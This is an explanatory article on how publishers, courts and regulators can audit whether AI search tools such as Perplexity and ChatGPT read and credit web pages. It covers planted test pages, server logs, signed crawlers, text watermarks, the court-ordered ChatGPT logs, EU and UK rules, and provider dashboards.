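Reddit designed its test to show both whether the tool had used a page and how the tool had obtained it. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in federal court in New York. It alleges that the scraping companies collected Google search results containing Reddit posts, and that Perplexity used material obtained this way.

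Reddit says it created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not accessible anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers reproduced its contents. Reddit concludes that Perplexity, or one of the other defendants, must have taken the text from Google's results.

That conclusion depends on the claim that only Google had access to the post. The complaint describes the test in three sentences and includes neither the post's text nor the queries. A stronger test would use many posts, some open only to Google, some open only to another search engine and some closed to everyone. If only the posts open to Google appeared in Perplexity's answers, a leak from Reddit's own systems would be a much less likely explanation.

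The defendants mostly dispute what the test means in law. In its *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint*, filed in March 2026, Perplexity calls the post a single instance and Reddit's inference speculation. It adds that even a correct inference would show only that Perplexity used search results that others had collected. A court deciding such a motion assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Perplexity didn't need to deny that the post appeared. In a public reply quoted in eWeek's *Reddit Sues Perplexity for Data Scraping*, Perplexity said it had accessed the data lawfully and accused Reddit of demanding payment anyway. SerpApi says in a press release carried by The Salem News Online that it accessed Google's public result pages, and that Reddit doesn't allege SerpApi ever visited Reddit's own site.

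An attribution audit would probably have found nothing wrong here. Perplexity says its answer engine later cited the test post, so the 2025 scoring method would count the post as credited. The dispute is about permission, which a list of citations can't settle. Reddit also alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told Perplexity in May 2024 to stop using its data. An outside observer had guessed from the same increase that the two companies had signed a licensing deal.

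On 31 July 2026, the court largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims under the US law against bypassing technical access controls, so most of the case is going ahead (internetcases, *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found it plausible that Perplexity itself bypassed Google's barrier, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches. The court dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, and one claim against SerpApi about copying technology.

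ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reports that the judge later let the main claim against Oxylabs proceed as well. The case continues without AWMProxy, which Reddit couldn't locate. SerpApi has brought antitrust counterclaims, and the judge has paused evidence-gathering on them while he considers whether to dismiss them. According to *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026), the counterclaims allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024. The rulings on Reddit's claims decide only whether its allegations, if true, would be enough to support those claims, not how the test post reached Perplexity.

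The court accepted that a barrier can count as an access control even if it blocks only automated programs. A researcher who collected Google results with such a program, to compare them with an AI tool's sources, might therefore face a similar claim.

### Server logs as a second record

A publisher can see a crawler's visits in its ordinary web server log, without setting up a special page. The log normally records the time of each request, the page requested, the network address it came from and the name the visitor gives itself. The newspaper with the heat-pump report could ask an AI search tool about the report, save the provider's source list and compare it with its own log.

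| | The source list includes the report | The source list leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The server recorded a visit | The two records agree | The list may be incomplete, or the visit had another purpose |
| The server recorded no visit | The tool probably used a stored copy or another company's index | Neither record suggests use, though a copy elsewhere may have supplied the text |

The top-right cell matters most for an audit, and timing helps to interpret it. Suppose the provider's crawler visits the report three times a day at random moments. The chance that it visits by coincidence in the ten seconds after the auditor's question is about 1 in 2,900, so the question very likely triggered any visit in that window. If the crawler instead visits a popular article every ten seconds on average, the chance of a coincidence is 63%, and a visit in that window is almost no evidence that the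 question triggered it.

The publisher can connect visits to answers more firmly by changing an invented detail on a test page on each visit. The page might call a fictional laboratory "Marlow" on the first visit and "Tarrant" on the second. An answer that mentions Marlow must have used text from the first visit, even if the user asked a week later.

Changing the detail doesn't reveal how many answers used the page, though. A provider may fetch a page once, store it, and use the copy to answer thousands of users. The publisher's log would show only one visit, so it couldn't be used to calculate a payment for each use.

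An AI search tool may also answer a question without visiting the source's site. Developers can restrict OpenAI's search to cached or indexed content, and some tools take results from another company's index. In those cases, the relevant request appears in someone else's log. According to figures Reddit subpoenaed from Google, the three scraping companies accessed about 3.1 billion result pages containing Reddit data in the first 13 days of July 2025. Those requests went to Google, so they would not appear in Reddit's logs, and the figures don't show how many of the pages, if any, went to Perplexity.

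Publishers can also miss visits to their own sites. Many use a delivery network, which keeps copies of pages on servers around the world and answers most requests itself. These publishers need the network's logs as well as their own.

Even a perfectly timed visit shows only that the tool asked for the page. In the heat-pump example, the tool opened 12 pages and passed text from six to the model, but all 12 publishers' logs would have looked much the same. The recorded visit might also be a request for robots.txt alone, as in Cloudflare's test of ChatGPT.

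### Signed crawler identities

Server logs are much less useful when the publisher can't tell who visited. The crawler's name appears in the user-agent field of each request, but anyone can put another company's name there. Official lists of network addresses help confirm that a visitor is genuine, but they can't identify a company using an unlisted address.

Reddit ran into this problem in January 2026, when it noticed that certain home internet addresses were requesting far more data than a person would. In its amended complaint, Reddit suggests that one of the defendants may be responsible but doesn't identify which. Perplexity replied that Reddit had nothing but suspicion to link the traffic to any of the defendants.

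A crawler can prove its identity with a digital signature. Its operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. Web Bot Auth is a proposed open standard for doing this, and Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT's agent was already signing its requests.

For an audit, the publisher should save the signature with the usual log entry. If the provider's source list later leaves out the page, the publisher can show an outside expert that the request came from someone holding the provider's key. An unsigned log entry is weaker evidence, because the publisher could have written it itself. The signature covers only the request, so to prove which text the website sent back, the publisher would need something like the notarised connections described earlier.

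Cloudflare also wants companies to use a separate crawler for each activity. If each crawler had its own signed identity, a publisher could distinguish a visit that adds a page to a search index from one made while a user waits for an answer. Only the second kind of visit would be strong evidence about a particular answer.

Signatures help websites recognise genuine crawlers and expose impostors that use a signed crawler's name. They don't identify a visitor that leaves the signature off. A provider that wanted to hide a visit could send an unsigned crawler or buy the page from a contractor. A website can prevent this only by detecting and refusing unsigned automated visitors.

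### How many planted pages would reveal an omission?

Planted pages can also test whether a provider's list of pages read is complete. The auditor publishes pages that each contain a different invented fact, then asks questions that depend on those facts. If an invented fact appears in an answer, the model must have read the text of the page containing it. The auditor then checks whether the provider's list includes every such page.

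Suppose the provider leaves a share f of consumed pages out of its list, choosing them at random. The chance that any one known page is on the list is 1 − f, and the chance that all n of them are is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one omission is therefore:

P(at least one omission) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 10% and 30 known pages, (0.9)^30 is about 0.04, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of catching the provider.

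| Share of consumed pages omitted | Chance with 10 known pages | Chance with 30 | Chance with 100 | Known pages for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |

These numbers can be small even for a tool that answers millions of questions, because the strength of the test depends on the size of the sample rather than the size of the full log. If all 30 known pages are on the list, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider omits less than about 9.5% of pages of this kind.

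Measuring how often pages are missing takes more work than detecting that some are. If three of the 30 pages are missing, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%.

The calculation fails badly if the provider doesn't omit pages at random, for example if it filters its logs in the way suspected in GPT-4o's case. The auditor knows that the model read a planted page because the page's invented fact appears in the answer, but the tool is likely to cite such a page. If the tool cited all 30 known pages and the provider removes only uncited pages from its list, all 30 will be on the list, and the auditor has no chance of detecting the omissions, however many there are.

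The auditor should therefore count only known pages that the answer used without citing. If the tool cites 80% of the planted pages it uses, the auditor would need about 150 successful plants to get 30 uncited cases. These cases still don't fully represent the pages that matter to publishers. A page that the model read and ignored leaves no invented fact in the answer, so the auditor can't add it to the sample. A provider could omit all such pages from the log without failing the test.

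Omissions may also come in groups. If a fault drops whole searches from the log, 30 planted pages found by a single search will all be missing or all be present. They then count as one observation, and the 96% falls to 10%. An auditor can reduce this risk by spreading the pages over different websites, topics and days.

A provider might also recognise the test. A new website with no visitors and a strange fact on every page is easy to spot, and a provider could list those pages accurately while omitting others. To make the test harder to detect, established publishers could add harmless invented details to ordinary pages, such as a code name for a piece of test equipment. They would have to avoid inventing anything a reader might rely on, because a tool that repeats the detail to an auditor will also repeat it to other users.

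The auditor could also wrongly accuse an honest provider of omitting pages. A page can seem to be missing because its address redirected, because the list gave the address in another form, or because the model read a copy. If each known page has a 1% chance of such a mismatch, an honest provider has a 26% chance of appearing to omit at least one of 30 pages. The auditor should examine every missing page by hand and repeat the test before calling it an omission. The test applies only to a list that the provider presents as covering the pages the model read.

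### Watermarks in the publisher's text

*Who Stole Your Data* (2025) plants facts in existing documents. A language model works several factual statements into a document so that it still reads naturally, then writes a question that requires both the original text and the added statements to answer. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the system retrieved the altered version.

Other watermarks need no added facts. *Ward* (2024) uses a bias in word choice that is too slight for a reader to notice. As a language model rewrites the publisher's document, a secret rule labels some of the possible next tokens "green", and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose them. If an AI tool borrows enough wording from the rewritten documents, its answers will contain more green tokens than chance would explain.

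If a fraction γ of all tokens is green, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The publisher counts the green tokens in the answers, G, and works out how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a quarter of tokens are normally green, but 30% of the tokens in the tool's answers are. In 400 tokens, the publisher would count 120 green ones instead of the expected 100, which gives a z of 2.3. That could happen by chance in about 1 in 100 tests. In 4,000 tokens, the same percentage gives a z of 7.3, which is too high to be realistically due to chance. The publisher therefore combines many answers, and learns that the tool used its collection but not which page supplied which answer.

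*Ward* needs only the system's answers. One of the earlier tests it adapts also required information about the probabilities the model gave to its words, which commercial providers may not disclose.

*Rent-a-RAG* (2026) puts the watermark in the meaning of the text. It concerns marketplaces where publishers license documents to a company that runs a retrieval system, and the publishers then cannot see how the company uses them. The method paraphrases each document so that the vector representing its meaning shifts slightly in a direction only the publisher knows. The publisher then looks for the same shift in the answers.

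On the main set of tests, which mixed documents from several publishers, this method detected unlicensed reuse in every audit within 23 answers. It was also the only method tested that reliably found the target publisher's documents without wrongly flagging others. The mark survived attempts to rewrite the answers, and none of the evasion strategies tested defeated detection without making the answers noticeably worse. The method also worked without changes on a second set of tests using clinical, legal and cybersecurity documents.

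Those results are impressive, but detecting reuse in a licensed collection is easier than auditing open web search. A search tool can retrieve an unmarked article on the same subject from another website, and it may still hold copies of the publisher's pages saved before they were rewritten. Anyone who republishes a marked article also republishes the mark, so detecting the mark doesn't show which website the tool visited. Newspapers may also object to the method, because a paraphrase that preserves the general meaning can still alter a quotation or a carefully worded legal claim.

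A publisher with a large archive could mark a random half of its new articles. If the mark appears only in answers about the marked articles, it is unlikely to be an accidental similarity in style. The publisher could then check the provider's source lists for the same questions. If none of its pages were listed, the publisher could reasonably ask whether the tool had read copies elsewhere or the provider had left the pages out.

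## Access through courts, regulators and publisher reports

A publisher that finds its pages missing from a source list can ask the provider why, but the provider doesn't normally have to answer. Courts and regulators can force it to hand over records. Providers also voluntarily give website owners dashboards that count how often AI answers show or mention their sites.

| Route | Who gets access | Which records | Level of detail | Can anyone check completeness? |
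|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order against OpenAI | Lawyers and experts for the plaintiffs | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Single conversations, without personal details | Partly, because the plaintiffs can question OpenAI about its records |
| EU Digital Services Act | Approved researchers, auditors and regulators | Data needed to study risks to society | Depends on the request | Auditors and regulators could |
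| UK rules for Google | Website owners | Impressions, clicks and general explanations | Totals across several AI features | Only the regulator |
| Providers' dashboards | Owners of a website or business | Counts of impressions, citations, mentions or clicks | Totals, some of them by page or topic | No, except for clicks |

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune, other news publishers and many authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A federal court in New York is handling 16 of these suits together. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her decisions when a party objects.

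The first order came on 13 May 2025, when Judge Wang told OpenAI in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

In July the news publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs from the tens of billions OpenAI keeps. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI offered 20 million instead and said it would remove personal and other private details with a custom tool. The publishers agreed but kept the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI changed its offer and said it would search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. The next day the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

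Whoever runs such a search decides what counts as a match. A search for the words "New York Times", for example, would miss an answer that paraphrased one of the newspaper's articles without naming it. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that a party that doesn't control the search can argue that it can't check whether the results are complete.

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the full sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Stein upheld both decisions on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That is the usual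 test when a district judge reviews such an order, so Stein didn't have to decide whether he would have ruled the same way.

OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds. In a memorandum of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) said the order would cause one of the largest transfers of personal information that a US district court had ever approved. It also said the publishers had conceded that at most 0.006% of the 20 million conversations (about 1,200) might help them show that ChatGPT recites their articles word for word. In a letter ten days earlier, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

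Wang and Stein rejected the objection for two main reasons. First, conversations that contain none of the plaintiffs' text can still be relevant, because OpenAI argues that its copying was fair use. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that fair use depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals, and that a broad sample could show how often they do. Second, the judges found that three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties use the evidence. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily.

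The logs go to the news publishers and to the authors suing as a class, but not to the public. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the confidentiality terms include an "attorneys' eyes only" level. Such a restriction would keep the records from the newspapers' own editors. The order gives no access to publishers outside the litigation or to researchers who want to repeat the 2025 audit.

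### Whether the sample shows what ChatGPT read

The sample probably doesn't reveal which pages ChatGPT read without citing. Wang's orders call the records "output logs", and Data Privacy and Security Insider describes the disputed conversations as prompts and outputs. Neither description covers search queries, lists of results or the text passed to the model. According to OpenAI's letter, Anthropic offered five million "prompt-output pairs", apparently the same kind of record, in a separate copyright case against it.

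OpenAI holds fuller records for at least some conversations. The chat histories that users donated to Amani and colleagues listed search results that the answers hadn't cited. If OpenAI produces the court sample in a similar format, it may include those lists. But the publishers were trying to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they need only the answers to do that.

Even with retrieval records, the sample would provide little evidence about AI search because of its dates. Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) dates the sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, so the sample includes at most the product's first month, along with any browsing by earlier versions of ChatGPT.

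The number of logs is large enough for most purposes. If 0.001% of conversations recited an article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, with a standard error of about 14. (The National Law Review puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which would make the total four billion rather than tens of billions. The discrepancy hardly affects the estimate.)

Deleted conversations are a more serious problem. A proposed order of June 2025 in the Southern District of New York's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) refers to the possibility, raised by the court, that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their conversations to avoid liability. The remaining conversations would then understate the behaviour that the publishers want to measure. Wang's preservation order can't fix this, because it applied only from May 2025, six months after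 the sample period ended, and couldn't bring back anything that OpenAI had already erased.

### Researchers and auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. From January 2027, researchers should be able to use these rules to demand data about ChatGPT.

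*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study "systemic risks", meaning serious harms that a large service might cause to society. Article 40(12) lets researchers without that approval get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. This public data is of little use for an attribution audit, because ChatGPT shows most answers only to the person who asked, and an uncited page doesn't appear on the interface.

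Vetted access looks more promising. The Act lists media pluralism as a risk area, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should therefore assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. A researcher could reasonably ask OpenAI for a random sample of answers, each with its search queries, retrieved pages, passages in the context and citations, and with anything that identifies users removed. No vetted researcher can have tested such a request on ChatGPT yet. The Act lets a company ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger confidential information, particularly trade secrets. OpenAI would probably make the trade-secret argument about its rankings.

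A newspaper can't use this route to settle its own dispute, because vetted researchers have to belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The newspaper could still benefit if their published research showed that ChatGPT often read news articles without crediting them.

The Act also requires designated companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor has a right to relevant data and could compare the source list that users see with OpenAI's internal record for the same answers, which no outsider can do today. But the audit assesses whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which do not include keeping a complete retrieval log, so an auditor might accept a well-argued risk assessment without examining any logs.

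The Digital Services Act already covers Google's AI answers when they appear inside Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models can fall under the Act if a company builds them into a designated service. Researchers at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch are acting on the same understanding, using vetted access to study whether AI Overviews take clicks from news sites.

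It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a hybrid service because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't seem to separate those functions, and think the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. A researcher studying attribution would want both kinds of answer, because a publisher can lose credit when ChatGPT answers from memory instead of searching.

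### The UK's rules for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given publishers rights they can use directly. It found that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for a dominant company. It imposed the first of these rules, the *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), on 3 June. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule protects a hobbyist's site as well as a national newspaper.

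According to the summary in the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (3 August 2026), Google must give publishers controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and information about how it uses that content to train its models and ground their answers. It must also give them the number of impressions and clicks their pages receive in AI features, the click-through rate, and referral data for judging the quality of the visits. Finally, Google must explain how it selects content for attribution, how it monitors the accuracy of those attributions, and how publishers can report a missing or inaccurate credit.

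The last item could help with individual complaints, but a publisher first has to know that a credit is missing. An explanation of how Google generally selects sources wouldn't reveal that, and neither would the metrics, which combine totals for links people saw or clicked across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. If AI Mode read a newspaper's report on heat pumps and linked only to a university study, the newspaper's numbers wouldn't change.

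Publishers can at least test the new controls. A newspaper could keep one section of its site out of Google's AI features, plant an invented detail there and ask AI Mode about it. If the answer included the detail, the control would have failed. The test will be easier once publishers can block single pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA page-level blocking was feasible but would need the nine-month implementation period, which runs to about March 2027.

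On 17 June the CMA added two more requirements, one on data portability and one on ranking. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. It must also explain how it ranks them and give publishers enough notice of material changes. That might stop Google from quietly favouring a commercial partner, but only the CMA can check the ranking data.

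### Why the EU's AI Act mostly leaves retrieval out

Strauss and colleagues hoped that regulators would use the EU's AI Act, a separate law from the Digital Services Act, to require search logs. But the Act's current duties for general-purpose models concern how companies build and test them. Under Article 53, the company behind such a model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, keep technical documentation and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. A page that a tool fetches while answering isn't training content unless the company later trains on it, so the summary doesn't have to mention it.

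The copyright policy required by the EU AI Act comes closest to covering retrieval, because it must respect publishers' machine-readable objections to text and data mining, but it doesn't record what a tool read. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content, but not to list sources. Article 12 requires logging for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, and a general search tool isn't normally one of them.

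Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine companies that break the rules. It can use these powers to enforce the Act's existing duties and to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. It might see retrieval records in the process, for example if it tested whether a model with web access could help with a cyberattack. But a publisher whose article went uncredited has no claim under these powers, and the Commission wouldn't have to show the publisher anything it found. The EU would need to add a new duty to get the search logs that Strauss and colleagues want.

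### What the dashboards count

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each give website owners some figures, but each company counts something different. *Google, OpenAI, And Microsoft Now Report AI Visibility* (Forrester, 2026) argues that the three sets of figures will never match.

Google reports impressions, meaning appearances in its AI answers. It announced the reports in June 2026 and opened them to all websites on 31 August, according to *Search Console AI Report* (Satish M, 2026). Site owners can see impressions in AI Overviews and AI Mode by page, country, device and date, but not clicks or the queries behind them. The UK requirement goes further than this general report because it also covers clicks.

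Microsoft's AI Performance report in Bing Webmaster Tools counts how often AI answers cite a site. It also shows which pages they cite and some of the "grounding queries" the AI used to find them. *Microsoft Just Proved A Point About Search Today* (Forrester, 2026) points out that site owners can now compare these figures with their ordinary search results in the same tool. The grounding queries are valuable because the model's searches can differ so much from users' questions. However, they come from searches that ended in a citation, and a publisher would learn more from searches that found its page but didn't lead to a citation. Bing says the data covers "Copilot and partners", according to *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (Seer Interactive, 2026), but a publisher can't tell from this description whose tools cited it.

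OpenAI opened ChatGPT's Business Hub on 10 November 2026 as part of a test programme for businesses. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* that owners prove their identity through a call or text to the business's main phone number, or through their website's domain settings. They can then see how often ChatGPT mentions the business, how many people click through to its site, and "discovery topics", which are common themes in the conversations that cite it.

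Rijo (2026), in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*, gives an example with 690 mentions and 24 clicks over 28 days, or about one click for every 29 mentions. The hub doesn't show the prompts. According to Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks*, a brand name alone doesn't count as a mention, so the total would exclude an answer that only named a newspaper as the source of a fact.

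Clicks are the only figure a publisher can compare with its own records. If Business Hub shows 24 clicks and the site's analytics show 22 visits from ChatGPT, the two roughly agree; small differences are normal because a person can click a link and close the page before it loads. Seer Interactive adds that ChatGPT's mobile app sends different referral data, which can make the visit count too low. For impressions, citations and mentions, the publisher has only the provider's count.

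None of the three dashboards shows pages that a model read but didn't cite. In the heat-pump example, the model read six pages and linked to three. The owners of the other three couldn't tell from these reports whether the tool had read their pages or never found them.

### What a sudden fall in citations can't reveal

In November 2026, Crowe reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. Google normally announces core updates, which are broad changes to its ranking system. A publisher can tell from its citation count that it has lost credit, but not why.

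A citation requires several things to happen in turn. Someone asks a relevant question, ChatGPT decides to search, the search returns the publisher's page, the model reads it, and the answer links to it. The expected number of citations is roughly:

citations = questions × share searched × share returned × share read × share cited

Suppose people ask ChatGPT 100,000 questions a month that a newspaper could help answer. ChatGPT runs a search for 50% of them, and 10% of those searches return an article from the newspaper. The model reads 50% of the returned articles and cites 40% of the ones it reads. That makes 2,500 articles read and 1,000 citations. A 90% drop in any one of these four rates would cut the citations by 90% if the other three stayed the same.

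| What changed | Articles read | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| ChatGPT searches for 5% of the questions instead of 50% | 250 | 100 |
| Searches return the newspaper 1% of the time instead of 10% | 250 | 100 |
| The model reads 5% of the returned articles instead of 50% | 250 | 100 |
| The model cites 4% of the articles it reads instead of 40% | 2,500 | 100 |

In the last row, ChatGPT uses the newspaper as much as before but has stopped crediting it, which would give the newspaper a strong complaint. In the second row, ChatGPT is answering from memory, and the newspaper has no more reason to complain than any other site. A smaller audience for the subject or a mixture of causes could produce the same fall. For example, if two of the shares each dropped to about a third of their former level, citations would also fall by about 90%.

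Published figures make several of these explanations plausible but don't show which is correct. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of ChatGPT's answers to free users who hadn't logged in involved no search. The same data shows government health sites, research sites and regulators rising in ChatGPT's US citation ranks while explanatory sites fell, which suggests a change in what the search returns or in what the model prefers to cite. Sites other than news publishers were affected too. *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) describes a Semrush study in which ChatGPT's citations of social media also fell, though Reddit still dominated them.

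If a newspaper's Google rankings are stable, its articles probably didn't suddenly get worse. But ChatGPT's search can rank pages differently from Google's, so a change to ChatGPT's search could remove the newspaper from its results without affecting the newspaper's position on Google.

Publishers without a licensing deal might suspect that OpenAI favours those with one. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, reports that news pages from licensed publishers averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each, compared with 6.9 for other publishers' pages. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those companies' tools. As Abu-Fadel says, the difference may not be causal, because OpenAI may have signed deals with publishers whose pages would have been cited more anyway. Retrieval records would make this easier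 to study. If ChatGPT's search returned both groups' pages equally often but its answers still cited the licensed ones more, a preference at the citation step would be a much better explanation.

The publisher can narrow down the causes a little, though only with indirect evidence. It can check its server logs to see whether OpenAI's crawler still visits, and it can repeat typical questions through OpenAI's API, which returns a list of sources on request. If the newspaper still appears in those lists but not in the answers, the cause in the last row of the table becomes more likely. The UK's rule on notice of material changes applies only to Google, so it doesn't require OpenAI to warn publishers.

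### Who counts the uses that publishers get paid for

Publishers' income is starting to depend on these counts. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes a move from "pay per crawl", in which an AI company pays each time its crawler fetches a page, to "pay per use", in which it pays only when the page contributes to an answer. Cloudflare switched to pay per use in July 2026, with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners. Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes, Microsoft through a marketplace where publishers license their content.

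Payment per use is harder for publishers to check than payment per crawl. Publishers can count crawls themselves because each one passes through their server or delivery network, but uses happen inside the AI company's systems. That company has an interest in a low count because it pays for the uses. An intermediary such as Cloudflare can count the pages it delivers, but it would presumably rely on the buyer to report which ones were used in answers. If Microsoft's Copilot buys content through Microsoft's own marketplace, Microsoft runs the market, counts the uses and pays for them.

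The contract also has to define what counts as a use. For the heat-pump answer, the tool opened 12 pages, passed text from six to the model and cited three. At a hypothetical price of one cent per use, the publishers would share 12, six or three cents, depending on the definition. A contract that paid for pages that "contribute" to an answer would be harder to apply, because someone would have to test each page's influence.

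Buyers may prefer to count citations, which are easy to see and relatively few. Pachal cites a study of more than 548,000 pages by the marketing company AirOps, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. That is close to the 14% of search results that ChatGPT cited in the donated chat histories. Pachal objects to treating the other 85% as worthless, and mentions an Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts, which found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credited it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't follow that every uncited page deserves payment, since some never reach the model.

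A publisher can run a limited check on a buyer's count of how often it used licensed pages. The publisher could add harmless invented details to some of those pages, ask questions that depend on them, and see whether the payment report includes each resulting use. This would catch obvious unreported uses, but not pages that the model read without repeating anything recognisable. A publisher signing a contract that pays for those reads too would do better to insist on an independent auditor with access to the buyer's logs.

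Payment reports may leave out some uses of a publisher's articles. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily crawl the web and sell access to what they collect, often to AI developers. They charge by the request, and Pachal gives Exa's price as $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text. These companies therefore count the pages they deliver, but a publisher that has no contract with them has no right to see how often they sold its articles.
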